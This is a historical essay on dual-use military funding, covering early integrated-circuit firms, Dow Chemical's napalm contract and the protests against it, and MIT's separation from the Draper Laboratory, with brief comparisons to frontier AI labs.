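Engineers used to build circuits by wiring separate parts together, and any part or joint could fail. Military equipment used more and more parts. *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, written by Air Force Systems Command in 1965, reports that the B-58 bomber had twelve times as many active electronic components as the B-17 of the Second World War. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a history of the government's role in the industry, cites a 1952 finding that 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment did not work satisfactorily because of faulty vacuum tubes. Transistors were more reliable than tubes, but the number of parts grew faster than reliability improved.

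Each service paid for its own remedy. The Army spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963 on small standard modules, the Navy worked on thin-film circuits, and the Air Force pursued what it called molecular electronics. The integrated circuit fit none of these programmes. Kilby developed it without government funding, but he knew the government was interested. The economist Richard Levin thinks Texas Instruments had only military customers in mind.

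The government contributed more to the chip by buying it once it existed than by helping to invent it. A 1977 MIT study that Slomovic quotes found that practically none of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from defence-sponsored projects. The Air Force's Systems Command later attributed the chip's "birth and explosive growth" to the Defense Department's policy, its own management and industry's response, but it was writing about its own achievements.

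### A market with one customer

Early chips were hard to make, and the difficulty grew quickly with the number of transistors. If half the transistors work, a circuit with two of them has a one in four chance of working, and a circuit with four has a one in sixteen chance. Even if 90% of the transistors work, only 12% of circuits with 20 transistors will. Berlin (2001) notes in *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968* that there was talk at the time that every working circuit would have to cost a fortune.

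Civilian buyers therefore stayed away. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm in 1960, decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 series of computers. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo Moon programme would use integrated circuits. The Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile.

Slomovic reproduces figures from the economist John Tilton, who estimated the government's purchases for the first three years. The figures cover chips for the Defense Department, NASA and several smaller agencies. Subtracting them from total shipments gives the sales to other buyers.

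| Year | Total US chip shipments ($ million) | Federal government ($ million) | Other buyers ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government bought more chips every year, even as its share fell. Between 1965 and 1968, its purchases doubled while other buyers' purchases grew ninefold. Civilian customers accounted for most purchases by 1967, five years after NASA's announcement.

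In 1962 the government bought 39% of all semiconductors, so most of the older products, such as transistors, went to private customers. A semiconductor company could have survived without government orders by selling transistors, but a company that wanted to make chips had no buyer except the government. The premise that staying at the frontier requires dual-use revenue therefore holds almost literally for chips for about three years, then weakens quickly.

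The history of chips therefore supports taking military money when civilians do not yet buy the technology. Frontier AI labs differ because they already have a large civilian market.

### How the price fell

A chip cost $32 in 1961 and $1.25 in 1971, according to figures from the writer Fred Kaplan cited in FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018). These figures are rough guides, since prices varied widely by type of chip. A simple Fairchild logic chip was already priced at 99 cents in Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965). Chips also gained components over the decade, so the cost of a given function fell further than the cost of a chip.

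Much of the fall in price came from practice in making the chips. According to Slomovic, the price per bit of memory chips in the 1970s fell to 68% of its previous level each time cumulative output doubled. If the earlier chips had followed the same learning curve, a fall from $32 to $1.25 would have taken a little over eight doublings, or about a 340-fold increase in cumulative output. Somebody has to buy the expensive early units. The armed forces were used to paying high prices, and in the middle and late 1950s they paid roughly twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers did.

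The government also paid suppliers while work was in progress, which reduced their risk. Its engineers reported faults in detail. It wanted a second supplier for important parts, so companies had to share know-how with their rivals. A young firm could therefore earn money by making another firm's design while it looked for its own customers.

Government orders alone did not create the civilian market. Berlin writes that the market developed more slowly than Noyce and his colleague Gordon Moore had expected. Fairchild eventually cut its prices so far that a chip cost less than buying and connecting the separate parts. Civilian demand might have come without Minuteman and Apollo, but probably later, though nobody can say by how much.

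### Minuteman II and Apollo

An onboard computer guided the Minuteman II missile to its target. Air Force Systems Command describes the missile as the first major weapon system to make widespread use of integrated circuits. The price and suppliers of the chips are less certain. The Fab, an online history with no named author, says that a single flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, cost about $55 in 1962, and that Texas Instruments made almost all the chips in the computer. *Cold War Armory* (Heinrich 2002), a study of military contracting in Silicon Valley, instead names Signetics, General Microelectronics and other companies founded by former Fairchild employees. Both accounts could be right if these companies supplied only a small share of the chips or started supplying them later.

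Fairchild became the main chip supplier for the Apollo guidance computer, which an MIT laboratory designed. FedTech reports that Fairchild shipped about 100,000 devices for Apollo in 1964, and that NASA was buying 60% of American chips by the middle of the decade. The 60% figure is probably too high if it refers to spending. Even at the 1961 price of $32, 100,000 chips would have cost $3.2 million, or about 8% of the value of all shipments in 1964. NASA had other suppliers and programmes, but they would have had to account for most of its purchases for its share to reach 60%.

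Because NASA is a civilian agency, a chip company that objected to nuclear missiles could, in principle, have sold only to Apollo. But Fairchild had relied on weapons work before it had a chip to sell. Its first contract, in October 1957, was to help convert a strategic bomber's electronics from vacuum tubes to transistors. A year later it won a $1.5 million order for transistors for the first Minuteman missile, slightly more than the $1.4 million its parent company had committed to starting the business.

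Heinrich finds that profits from Minuteman, a nuclear missile, paid for Fairchild's development of the planar process, which forms transistors under a flat protective layer on the surface of the silicon. Noyce's integrated circuit depended on this process. According to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*, the historian Christophe Lécuyer calls the planar process the most important innovation in the industry's history. Without Minuteman, Fairchild might still have found the money elsewhere.

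### Two ways of taking the money

Texas Instruments let the military pay for development. The Air Force gave it a $1.15 million contract to design and make silicon circuits for particular functions. Kilby had built his first circuits by hand, using germanium. The contract helped the company turn them into something it could manufacture, and Slomovic considers this support critical.

Fairchild sold finished parts to the military but tried to keep the military out of its laboratory. Noyce later said that military funds never exceeded 4% of the company's research and development budget. Moore, who ran research, estimated in early 1963 that government contracts had accounted for about 5% of the laboratory's effort the year before. The two figures measure slightly different things and come from company executives, but both are small.

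Noyce's main reason was that the armed services knew too little about semiconductors to supervise the work. A company with a research contract had to answer to "a critic of the research" who, Noyce thought, was unable to judge it. He believed few research directors anywhere were good enough for the job, and those few were rarely career officers.

Fairchild also paid for its own research because this let it keep its processes and designs to itself. In the 1960s NASA began to claim the patent rights to inventions that contractors made with its money, and to license them to other contractors. Other agencies later did the same.

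Secrecy could also be a problem. When Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947, its managers worried that the military would classify the device and restrict it to military uses, so they told the armed services about it only a week before the public announcement.

Fairchild accepted some research contracts. Harry Sello, who worked there, recalled that it chose government projects carefully, looking for work that would also help its commercial products. Moore said the government contracts had given the laboratory "invaluable experience". At the end of the 1960s, Fairchild accepted Pentagon research money to develop Poseidon missile chips that could withstand the effects of a nuclear explosion. Civilian demand for such chips was low, so companies had little reason to fund the research themselves.

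The 4% figure covers only direct payments for research. It leaves out the profits from military sales, including those that paid for the planar process, so it does not measure how much Fairchild depended on the military. A company could follow Noyce's rule and still get all its revenue from military orders. The rule did affect who decided how the money was used. An officer who pays for a research project can say what it should study, but when he buys transistors, the company's managers decide how to spend the profit.

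### Whether the buyer changed the companies

Fairchild kept control of its research, but its military customers changed how it made things. Lécuyer found that the company greatly improved its manufacturing to meet the reliability standards for the Minuteman missile. Autonetics, the contractor for the missile's guidance system, required Fairchild to document its processes and build special production lines for highly reliable parts.

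By the end of 1961, Fairchild had become the country's largest maker of high-performance silicon transistors. When it moved further into civilian markets in the 1960s, its reliability helped it compete with more established firms, including Texas Instruments. In 1965 it shipped one family of chips in quantities of half a million or more.

Texas Instruments did at least as well as Fairchild. It ranked first among American semiconductor manufacturers in 1960 and 1965, and first in integrated circuits in 1975 and 1980. Fairchild ranked eighth, third, second and fifth in those years. The rankings exclude companies such as IBM that made chips mainly for themselves. According to Heinrich's figures, by 1978 military and aerospace customers bought 11% of Texas Instruments' chips and 9% of Fairchild's, compared with an industry average of 12%.

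There is little sign that development contracts trapped Texas Instruments, or that avoiding them gave Fairchild a lasting advantage. Fairchild's troubles in the late 1960s had other causes, including poor communication between divisions and the loss of its best managers. Charles Sporck, the general manager, left in 1967, and Noyce and Moore left to found Intel the next year. A modest benefit from Noyce's rule would be hard to detect by comparing only two companies.

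The growth of civilian demand probably did more to protect both companies, as the experience of their neighbour Varian Associates suggests. Varian made microwave tubes for radar and other military equipment, and military sales were 65% of its business when the Pentagon cut its purchases in 1963. It lost $1 million in 1964. Its managers tried to move into civilian products and reduced the military share to 46% by 1966, but civilian demand for its tubes was shrinking as semiconductors replaced them. After another loss in 1971, the company gradually returned to military work, which rose to 60% of sales. Varian had too little else to sell, whereas computer makers and other civilian customers came to want what the chip companies already made.

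The civilian market also shifted bargaining power from the government to the manufacturers. By 1973 the government's share of all semiconductor purchases had fallen to 6%, and manufacturers had become reluctant to make the special chips it needed. In 1979 the Defense Department had to start a programme to develop its own advanced chips with selected contractors, and Intel refused to take part. The programme was expected to cost about $200 million, but its cost had approached $1 billion by 1988.

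Noyce kept his aversion to military research money when he moved to Intel, and the company developed the microprocessor without any. It still sold military versions of its products. In 1980 it gave a government weapons laboratory a free licence to one of its processor designs, and hardened versions of that processor went into the guidance system of the Pershing II missile. Noyce's rule protected the company from the military's influence but did not restrict how the military used the chips.

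### Companies with no promise to break

Neither Texas Instruments nor Fairchild had told its staff or customers that it would give up sales to avoid harm. Both wanted to sell as many electronic components as possible, and missile contracts helped them do it. We therefore can't tell from their success whether a cautious company would stay cautious while it depended on the military, or whether people who had trusted its caution would keep trusting it.

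Some people in Silicon Valley later seem to have preferred to forget the military's part in its growth. A venture capitalist who had worked there since 1963 told the *New York Times* in 2000 that he did not think government had ever had a role in it. Advanced Micro Devices, a chip company founded by another former Fairchild executive, was the Pentagon's fifth-largest direct supplier of integrated circuits in 1991, according to Heinrich. When antiwar protesters were targeting large defence contractors that year, a company spokesperson worried about publicity that would make it look like a major player in the military-industrial complex.

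## Dow Chemical and napalm, 1965 to 1969

Unlike the early chip companies, Dow Chemical hardly depended on military orders, but a small contract for napalm made it the main corporate target of students who opposed the Vietnam War. The protests made Dow famous but affected its sales and hiring much less than either side might have expected.

### A small contract for a new kind of napalm

Napalm is gasoline thickened into a gel that sticks to whatever it lands on, including skin, as it burns. First World War flamethrowers used raw gasoline, which burned too quickly to be fully effective. In 1942 Harvard scientists working with the US Army developed a thickener that slowed the burning and increased the weapon's range. American commanders in Vietnam valued napalm because it splashed into foxholes and tunnels, where ordinary bombs were less effective.

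In 1965 the Air Force developed a napalm formula with polystyrene, a plastic, as a main ingredient. The government asked Dow, a leading producer of polystyrene, to bid. Dow won a contract and mixed the plastic with gasoline and benzene at a small plant in Torrance, California. Other companies had also made napalm, but by late 1967 Dow was the only producer, according to its president, Herbert D. Doan, who defended the contract in the company's magazine.

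TIME's *Students: Ire Against Fire*, from November 1967, puts Dow's napalm sales so far that year at $5.17 million, or 0.5% of its worldwide sales of $1,034 million. Doan expected napalm to make up about 0.25% of sales for the whole year and an even smaller share of profits. Sales to all branches of government were less than 5% of Dow's total. About 100 of its 35,000 employees made napalm.

Dow clearly didn't need the money from napalm, and its executives often said so because it supported their claim to be acting on principle. In May 1969, Doan and the chairman, Carl Gerstacker, even said Dow was losing money on the work, according to a wire report in State News (1969).

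Dow relied on the government's word about how the armed forces used napalm. Doan quoted the Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, who denied that the military used napalm indiscriminately. He also cited General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said the armed forces took every precaution they could to protect civilians without hamstringing their operations. Dow had no evident way to check either statement.

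### From the first pickets to Madison

Antiwar campaigners in California first targeted a local manufacturer in 1965, according to *Napalm*, a Times Higher Education review of a history of the weapon. They soon turned to Dow. In late May 1966 about 75 people picketed its New York office and handed out leaflets, while a smaller group picketed its Torrance plant. The New York protesters asked shoppers to boycott Dow products such as Saran Wrap, a plastic food wrap. That August, Students for a Democratic Society, a left-wing student organisation, held a rally at Dow's headquarters.

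The first campus protests followed in October 1966, at Berkeley and at Wayne State University in Michigan. In January 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* published about 20 photographs of Vietnamese children whom American attacks had burned or injured. The protests then grew quickly. Dow planned to interview students at 330 colleges in the 1967–68 school year, so opponents across the country could confront the company without travelling to Midland.

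On October 18, 1967, hundreds of students at the University of Wisconsin in Madison filled a building where Dow was due to hold interviews. University officials called the city police, who drove the students out and used tear gas. Pop History Dig's *Dioxin History* reports that 47 students and 19 police officers went to the hospital. According to the historian Robert Neer's *supplementary notes* to his book on napalm, the university temporarily banned Dow from campus, suspended 13 students and fired three faculty members who had joined a strike over the affair.

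A week later, about 250 Harvard students barricaded a Dow laboratory director in a conference room for seven hours. Dow's recruiters faced 133 campus demonstrations in 1967 alone. Dow started a newsletter called *Napalm News* to tell managers and recruiters where to expect more demonstrations.

### The duty to supply an elected government

Doan argued that Dow should make what American soldiers needed in wartime if it could. Critics compared this to the defence of German industrialists at the Nuremberg trials, who said they had only followed orders. Doan replied that the American government, unlike Hitler's, represented the people and responded to them. He said Dow had made a moral judgment to support the government's long-range goals, even if its managers disagreed with particular decisions. Dow would withdraw that support if despotic leaders took over, and was willing to "stand judgment"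 if history proved it wrong.

This position has a good democratic argument behind it. Voters can't remove a chemical company's board the way they can remove a government, so if every important supplier decided which wars to equip, a few executives could block a policy that most voters wanted. *Dow Chemical Recruiter Triggers U-M Teach-In* (Ann Arbor News, 1967) reports that one speaker at the University of Michigan teach-in urged opponents of the war to work mainly through political parties. He thought companies should respond to pressure from their customers and employees.

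The same speaker gave a reason to doubt that elections were enough. He said that many people like him had worked to defeat a presidential candidate who would have bombed North Vietnam, and felt "swindled" when Lyndon Johnson, the candidate they preferred, won in 1964 and then bombed it. A vote every four years gives the public little control over a particular war, and even less over a particular weapon.

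Doan's exception also weakens his argument. If a company can judge the government's long-range goals, it has already taken on some of the moral responsibility that Doan leaves to voters, and it needs to explain why it can't also judge what a weapon does to people. His test for withdrawing support was so demanding that it would hardly ever apply in a democracy.

Dow might not have stopped napalm production by refusing to bid. Officials could have bought napalm elsewhere, and Dow's lawyers pointed out that the government might order the company to make it under the Defense Production Act of 1950. But Dow had bid for its contract. Doan's argument gives a company a strong reason to obey a lawful order, but a weaker reason to compete for the work.

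### Medical Committee for Human Rights v. SEC

Some opponents tried to change Dow's policy through its shareholders. The Medical Committee for Human Rights, a civil rights organisation of health professionals, had received five shares as a gift. In March 1968 its chairman, Quentin Young, asked Dow to let shareholders vote on a proposal to sell napalm only with "reasonable assurance" that the buyer would not use it on human beings. This usage restriction would have ruled out the weapon's main use. Young also argued that napalm was bad for business because it made recruitment harder and hurt sales abroad.

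Dow answered that the request was too late for that year's meeting. In 1969 the Committee simplified its proposal to a ban on making napalm, and Dow refused to put it on the ballot. Its lawyers argued that choosing products and customers was ordinary business for managers to decide, and that the proposal was mainly political. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, did not object to Dow's decision, so the Committee took the SEC to court.

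In July 1970 the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit sent the matter back to the SEC. Tamm (1970), in *Medical Committee for Human Rights, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent*, cited against the company its executives' repeated public statements that they made napalm in spite of business considerations. Judge Tamm reasoned that if the decision was moral and political, managers were no better qualified to make it than the shareholders who owned the company. He distinguished everyday business judgment from managers using a large corporation as if it were their own to carry out their "political or moral predilections".

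Tamm's reasoning gives shareholders a say in the company's moral choices, so it would also apply to managers who turned down profitable weapons work because they disapproved of it.

Dow later put the proposal to a vote, and less than 3% of the voting stockholders supported it. In 1972 the Supreme Court declared the case moot and set aside the lower court's ruling. The vote is weak evidence of what shareholders would have done in 1968, because Dow had stopped making napalm before it was held.

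### Recruits, customers, shareholders and the public

Despite the protests, Dow interviewed 9,595 students on campuses between September 1967 and March 1968, about 10% more than a year earlier, according to TIME's *Employment: How Dow Did*. College placement officers thought the publicity might have helped, and some students went to interviews to defy the demonstrators.

Interviews are an imperfect measure because they leave out the people who stayed away. Dow's chief recruiter, Ramon Rolf, worried about missing the "bright, sensitive individual" who would not push through a mob. Doan saw no decline in the quality of applicants, but acknowledged that Dow might have lost outstanding future scientists without knowing it. A company can lose people with strong moral objections even if applications don't fall, and those people may be the most likely to object to its later decisions.

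Dow was also fortunate in where it recruited. Its communications director, Richard Long, told the public relations journalist Holmes (1990) that the company hired mostly chemists and chemical engineers from the Midwest and Southeast. He thought most of the protest came from liberal arts students in the East and California. Duane Koch, a chemical engineering student at Wisconsin, interviewed with Dow despite the protests and worked there for about 34 years.

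Tamm noted, however, that Dow's management had described napalm at the time as harmful to recruitment and public relations. Executives had an incentive to stress the harm when they wanted to show they were acting on principle and to play it down when they wanted to reassure investors, so the interview figures are better evidence than their statements.

Doan detected no effect on sales, and Long said no customer had ever left because of napalm. Dow made more than 800 products and sold most of them to other businesses, so shoppers could boycott Saran Wrap but little else. Later users of AI products could boycott a company more easily, by switching chatbots.

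The effect on shareholders is harder to judge. Doan knew that some had sold their stock in protest but could not gauge how much this mattered. Gerstacker later reported that the number of stockholders had fallen by more than 5,000 in a year, the largest drop Dow had ever had. Other investors must have bought those shares, and people sell for many reasons, so we can't infer from the drop whether the protests lowered the share price.

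The best figures on public opinion come from the polling firm Opinion Research. According to Neer's notes, it found that 64% of people viewed Dow favourably in 1965 and 60% in 1970. Over the same period, favourable views of the whole chemical industry fell from 55% to 43%, so Dow's lead over its industry grew from 9 points to 17. Gerstacker concluded that the company was "bucking a trend".

That result is surprising after four years of pickets and photographs of burned children. Many Americans backed the war or respected a company that supported the troops. Their approval could have offset the loss of goodwill among the war's opponents, so the averages may hide strong reactions on both sides. The figures also come from Dow's chairman, who had reason to choose flattering ones.

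Dow's standing with officials probably improved, if anything. The mayor of Torrance publicly praised the company's courage and patriotism in January 1968, according to Beachcomber's *Napalm Burned at City Hall*. A company that keeps supplying a weapon despite damaging protests gives the military good evidence that it will be a reliable supplier. The same behaviour gave protesters evidence that Dow would not give up a sale to avoid harm.

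### Napalm's lasting effects, and Agent Orange

Pickets became less common in the year before November 1969, but people associated Dow with napalm for much longer. Dow had been little known outside its industry and home state before the protests made it a household name. Long said that some of the campus radicals of the 1960s had since become editors, congressional aides and environmentalists. Dow had kept its customers and recruits, but some of its critics could now influence its press coverage and regulation.

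Later disputes make it hard to say how much of Dow's bad reputation came from napalm. Dow was also the largest of nine suppliers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military sprayed to strip forest cover in Vietnam. The herbicide contained dioxin, a toxic contaminant from manufacturing. Agent Orange attracted much less protest than napalm during the war, but the dispute over it grew in the 1970s and 1980s as veterans developed illnesses that they attributed to it. In 1984 Dow and other manufacturers settled a veterans' lawsuit for $180 million.

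Dow also fought regulators at home over dioxin and other chemicals, and in the mid-1980s it began an advertising campaign costing more than $50 million to improve its image. Holmes reports that Opinion Research later found that favourable views of Dow had risen by almost 50%, reversing an 11-year decline. If that rise came in the second half of the 1980s, as the campaign's timing suggests, the decline began in the mid-1970s, several years after Dow stopped making napalm. The dioxin disputes are a more likely cause than napalm, though memories of napalm may have made people quicker to distrust Dow.

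### The next supplier

Dow finished its last napalm contract in May 1969. That autumn, American Electric of Los Angeles won the next one, worth about $10 million. Dow had also bid, and its spokesman said it would bid again. Few people noticed that Dow had stopped making napalm, and in November, six months after production ended, students at Notre Dame locked up a Dow recruiter over it, as TIME's *Corporations: Dow Drops Napalm* reported.

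It is unclear whether Dow wanted to win the contract. Before the bidding, clergy and other campaigners who picketed its annual meeting in May said they had heard that Dow might leave the business by deliberately bidding too high. Dow denied this. The law professor Haan (2019) thinks that public controversy and shareholder pressure almost certainly influenced Dow's decisions (*Civil Rights and Shareholder Activism*). That seems plausible, because a losing bid would have let Dow escape the protests without refusing the government or conceding anything to its critics. But the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm* leaves open why Dow lost, and outsiders could not distinguish a deliberate loss from an ordinary loss to a cheaper competitor.

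Either way, the military found another supplier. In 1967, fourteen members of the *Harvard Crimson*'s staff had dissented from an editorial supporting the protest, writing that "dozens of companies" would compete for the contract if Dow gave it up. Napalm was easy to make, and Dow had needed only a small plant and about 100 workers. On this evidence, Dow was easy to replace, and its departure probably spared few people in Vietnam.

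Still, the handover doesn't show what would have happened if Dow had publicly refused in 1967, when it was the only producer. The military might have had to wait for another company to start production, and a refusal by a large, conservative manufacturer could have encouraged others to refuse. Dow instead lost a routine competition and offered to bid again, so other companies had no refusal to follow.

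The replaceability argument also does little to justify Dow's decision to take the work. Dow did not claim to restrict how the military used napalm, so it could not claim to prevent harm by keeping out a careless supplier. Its napalm would have burned people in the same way as American Electric's. If another company would have made just as much, Dow's participation neither added to the harm nor reduced it by much. Dow also earned very little money from the work.

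### Why so small a contract drew so much protest

Dow ranked 75th among the Pentagon's largest contractors in the 1966–67 fiscal year and fell out of the top 100 the next year. Lockheed Aircraft supplied the Defense Department with $1,531 million of equipment in one year, nearly 300 times Dow's napalm sales for most of 1967. Neither Dow's share of military spending nor the napalm contract's share of Dow's own sales can explain why students across the country singled it out.

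Protesters probably singled out Dow mainly because napalm's harm was visible. Lindley's *American Hellfire* credits photographs of wounded civilians, including small children, with sparking the student demonstrations against the company. Most military supplies contribute to injuries less directly, and a photograph of a bombed village doesn't show who made the aircraft's parts. Doan said many protest leaders would readily admit they had chosen Dow because of the emotions napalm could arouse.

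Being the only supplier also made Dow easy to blame. If several companies had made napalm, each could have pointed to the others, and campaigners would have had to divide their efforts. Napalm also had a short, memorable name that was easy to put on a placard, and Dow sold a household brand that people could boycott.

Dow also supplied Agent Orange for the Vietnam War, but students paid far less attention to it at the time than to napalm. Dow provided around a third of the nearly 13 million gallons that the military used, but eight other contractors also supplied it, and its health effects took years to become a public issue. The comparison can't separate the effect of delayed harm from that of having many suppliers, but it suggests that Dow's military work alone was not enough to provoke the protests.

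Protesters also planned a demonstration and a candlelight vigil against American Electric in Long Beach, California, in December 1969, soon after it won the contract. But the company had no consumer product like Saran Wrap to boycott, and by then people already associated napalm with Dow.

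## MIT gives up its weapons laboratory, 1969 to 1973

Unlike Dow, which stopped making napalm because it lost a contract, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) chose to get out of missile work. In 1970, after a year of protests, it decided to part with the laboratory that designed guidance systems for the Navy's nuclear missiles. The laboratory became an independent nonprofit company in 1973, and its engineers kept designing missile guidance systems. Like a frontier lab, MIT had a public purpose, a reputation to protect and a military customer that supplied much of its money.

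### Guidance for missiles and Moon landings

Charles Stark Draper, an engineer who taught at MIT, founded the Instrumentation Laboratory in the early 1930s. It specialized in inertial navigation, which works out a vehicle's position from its own movements. Gyroscopes measure changes in direction, accelerometers measure changes in velocity, and a computer adds these up from a known starting point. An enemy can't jam the system because it needs no outside signals. In 1953 the laboratory's equipment steered a bomber from Massachusetts to Los Angeles, and the pilot touched the controls only once.

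In 1957 the Navy hired the laboratory to design the guidance system for Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile. *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), the laboratory's own history, explains that it designed each system and built prototypes, and that companies then manufactured the production versions. The laboratory later did the same for Polaris's successor, Poseidon.

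NASA chose the laboratory in 1961 to design the guidance for its Apollo spacecraft, including the computer that needed so many early chips. The engineers reused the Polaris missile's measuring unit with minor changes. According to *In the Public Interest* (2002), an MIT faculty committee's report, almost all the laboratory's research contracts had been military before Apollo, which raised the civilian share to about half. At the height of the programme the laboratory had more than 2,000 employees.

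### A large budget and little control

MIT received $108 million from the Pentagon in one year, more than any other university, according to Time's *Universities*, an article from autumn 1969. Only $17 million of this paid for research on campus. Most of the rest went to the Instrumentation Laboratory and to Lincoln Laboratory. MIT ran Lincoln, which specialised in radar and air defence, for the armed forces outside Boston. The two laboratories accounted for about $120 million, or almost 70%, of the $176 million that MIT spent on research in fiscal 1969. MIT's general and educational expenses were $66 million the following year.

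These figures exaggerate how much the university depended on the work, because much of the money went straight to the laboratories' staff and subcontractors. But MIT did rely on some of it. The 2002 report says giving up the Instrumentation Laboratory had "severe financial consequences" but gives no figure.

Time reported that MIT's administrators had "virtually no control" over which projects the two laboratories took on. Visiting committees repeatedly warned MIT about the laboratories' growth. MIT discussed loosening or cutting its ties with them in 1956 and 1963 but changed nothing.

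### The protests and the Pounds panel

On March 4, 1969, MIT students and faculty stopped their research for a day to discuss the misuse of science. According to a book review on the history site Bunk, a faculty group called the Union of Concerned Scientists persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection, while students could treat it as a strike if they wished.

The student-led Science Action Coordinating Committee then concentrated on the Poseidon missile, which could carry several warheads aimed at different targets. The Committee argued that such missiles would speed up the arms race. When students planned to march on the laboratory in April, Draper met them and took some to lunch. The Committee asked MIT's president, Howard Johnson, to suspend all weapons research. He refused, but appointed a panel of students, faculty and laboratory staff under William Pounds, dean of MIT's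 management school. MIT accepted no new classified projects while the panel worked.

The panel's majority wanted MIT to keep both laboratories but change their work. It recommended more civilian projects, less secrecy, closer links with teaching and a standing committee to advise on which work to accept. The laboratories would stop developing prototype weapons except in a grave national emergency. Time magazine pointed out that an emergency might not leave enough time to develop one.

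All the members agreed that Poseidon was too close to production to be suitable for a university, but they disagreed about the laboratory's work on vertical-takeoff aircraft. The majority defended it because the aircraft were far from production and might one day carry passengers between cities. Noam Chomsky, a linguist at MIT and a prominent opponent of the war, replied that the aircraft's main use would be "repressing domestic insurgency" in countries under American influence.

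The majority judged a project by how close it was to becoming a working weapon, while Chomsky judged it by what it would probably do. The majority's test was easier to apply, but it gave odd results. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory under the new policy, even though Lincoln had developed a radar that found Viet Cong fighters beneath jungle cover.

Chomsky did not want MIT to get rid of the laboratories either. *Campus best place to keep an eye on the military* (Knight, 2016) reports his view that any military research should be done in universities. Many of the student activists also wanted to convert the laboratories rather than separate them from MIT. Draper, however, called the panel's investigation an "inquisition", and many of his staff objected to any change in their research.

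### The attempt at conversion

The faculty voted 450 to 11 to try the panel's recommendations. In October 1969 the executive committee of the MIT Corporation, the university's governing board, ruled out new obligations to design systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons". MIT could still advance technology with defence applications.

Draper opposed the policy and lost his post as director. MIT announced his departure as a retirement, but he told the *New York Times*, "I was fired." The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969) reports that he did not object to a laboratory for urban problems but saw no reason to tear down the existing one. He also expected some researchers to leave MIT because there was too little money for civilian projects.

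The new director, Charles Miller, was supposed to bring in work on urban problems. Radicals soon obtained a private memo he had sent to Johnson and said it proved the conversion was "nothing but a fraud", according to Sternhell (1969), in *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC*. Miller strongly denied this. Knight reproduces an article from a radical newspaper, the *Old Mole*, which called the conversion phony because the laboratories could still do everything short of a weapon's final development.

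The radicals were right that the policy left plenty of room for military research. The conversion to civilian work also lacked a customer. Administrators agreed that the money would have to come from Washington, where the Nixon administration was cutting budgets. Apollo had shown that the laboratory could do civilian work on a large scale when a government agency paid for it, but no agency was offering comparable funding for housing or transport.

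Demonstrators tried to block the laboratory's entrances in November, but police cleared them by 9:45 a.m. The new policy caused the laboratory more trouble than the protest. A committee under the chemist John Sheehan, which staff nicknamed the "Morals Committee", reviewed every research proposal from the two laboratories. The Navy was starting work on its next missile, Trident I, and the laboratory considered the guidance contract essential to its future. MIT delayed the laboratory's proposal for the contract because it might violate the policy.

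In May 1970 Johnson announced that Lincoln could operate under the policy but the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed after Draper, could not. MIT would therefore give it up. The laboratory first became a separate division with its own board, whose chairman, Albert Hill, made Draper its temporary president. Hill's team considered selling it to its employees or to a defence contractor before choosing to make it an independent nonprofit. The separation took effect on July 1, 1973. The Pentagon's research director, John Foster, helped arrange it, and all government contracts moved to the new company.

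### Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute

Stanford University had faced a similar choice a year earlier. It had set up the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946 to help the region's economy through commercial research, but commercial clients did not cover the costs. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) describes how a new director pursued military contracts. Within a few years, SRI's contract revenue rose from $2 million to $10 million, and an annual loss of $60,000 became a surplus of $325,000. By 1965, government contracts brought in 82% of SRI's revenue. The military supplied 78% of that government money, or about 64% of total revenue.

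SRI clearly drifted far from its mission of regional growth. It needed military funding to stop losing money, and by the late 1960s its work included research on chemical weapons and on surveillance for fighting insurgents in Thailand.

A committee of students and faculty considered what Stanford should do with SRI. The majority proposed selling SRI to itself, on terms that forbade chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. Some members thought such terms were too vague to enforce and wanted the university to get the best price and spend the money on good causes. A radical minority wanted Stanford to take control and redirect the research, because they thought a sale would not stop the work, even with restrictions. SRI's employees had little sympathy for restrictions, and many wanted to leave the university.

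In May 1969 Stanford's trustees decided to sell SRI without restrictions. They said that special limits would cripple a first-rate research organisation, and expressed only a hope that SRI would do more for society. The terms announced in January 1970 required SRI to pay 1% of its gross operating revenue each year until it had paid $25 million. At its 1969 revenue of $58 million, SRI would have paid $580,000 a year for about 43 years. Stanford therefore gave up its say over SRI's research but kept a financial interest in its growth, including growth in military work.

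### More missiles after separation

The Draper Laboratory's weapons work continued and probably grew. The Navy gave it responsibility for the Trident I guidance system in 1971, while the laboratory was still legally part of MIT. The board's 1969 ruling seems to forbid this kind of contract, so MIT had apparently stopped applying the rule to a laboratory it was about to release. Trident I entered service in 1979. The laboratory also developed guidance for Trident II, which was more accurate than Trident I, and for the Air Force's MX, a missile with up to ten warheads that was accurate enough to attack an enemy's nuclear forces.

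Morgan and colleagues report that the laboratory grew through the 1970s and into the 1980s, though some people had predicted it would not survive. In 1988 it had slightly more than 2,000 full-time employees, about as many as at the height of Apollo. It still worked for NASA, including on the Space Shuttle, so the staff numbers don't measure how much of its work was military. But Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* found that nuclear guidance systems dominated its priorities around 1980. A spokesman said then that its focus had basically not changed since it left MIT, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Endurance Marks Draper Lab Protests*.

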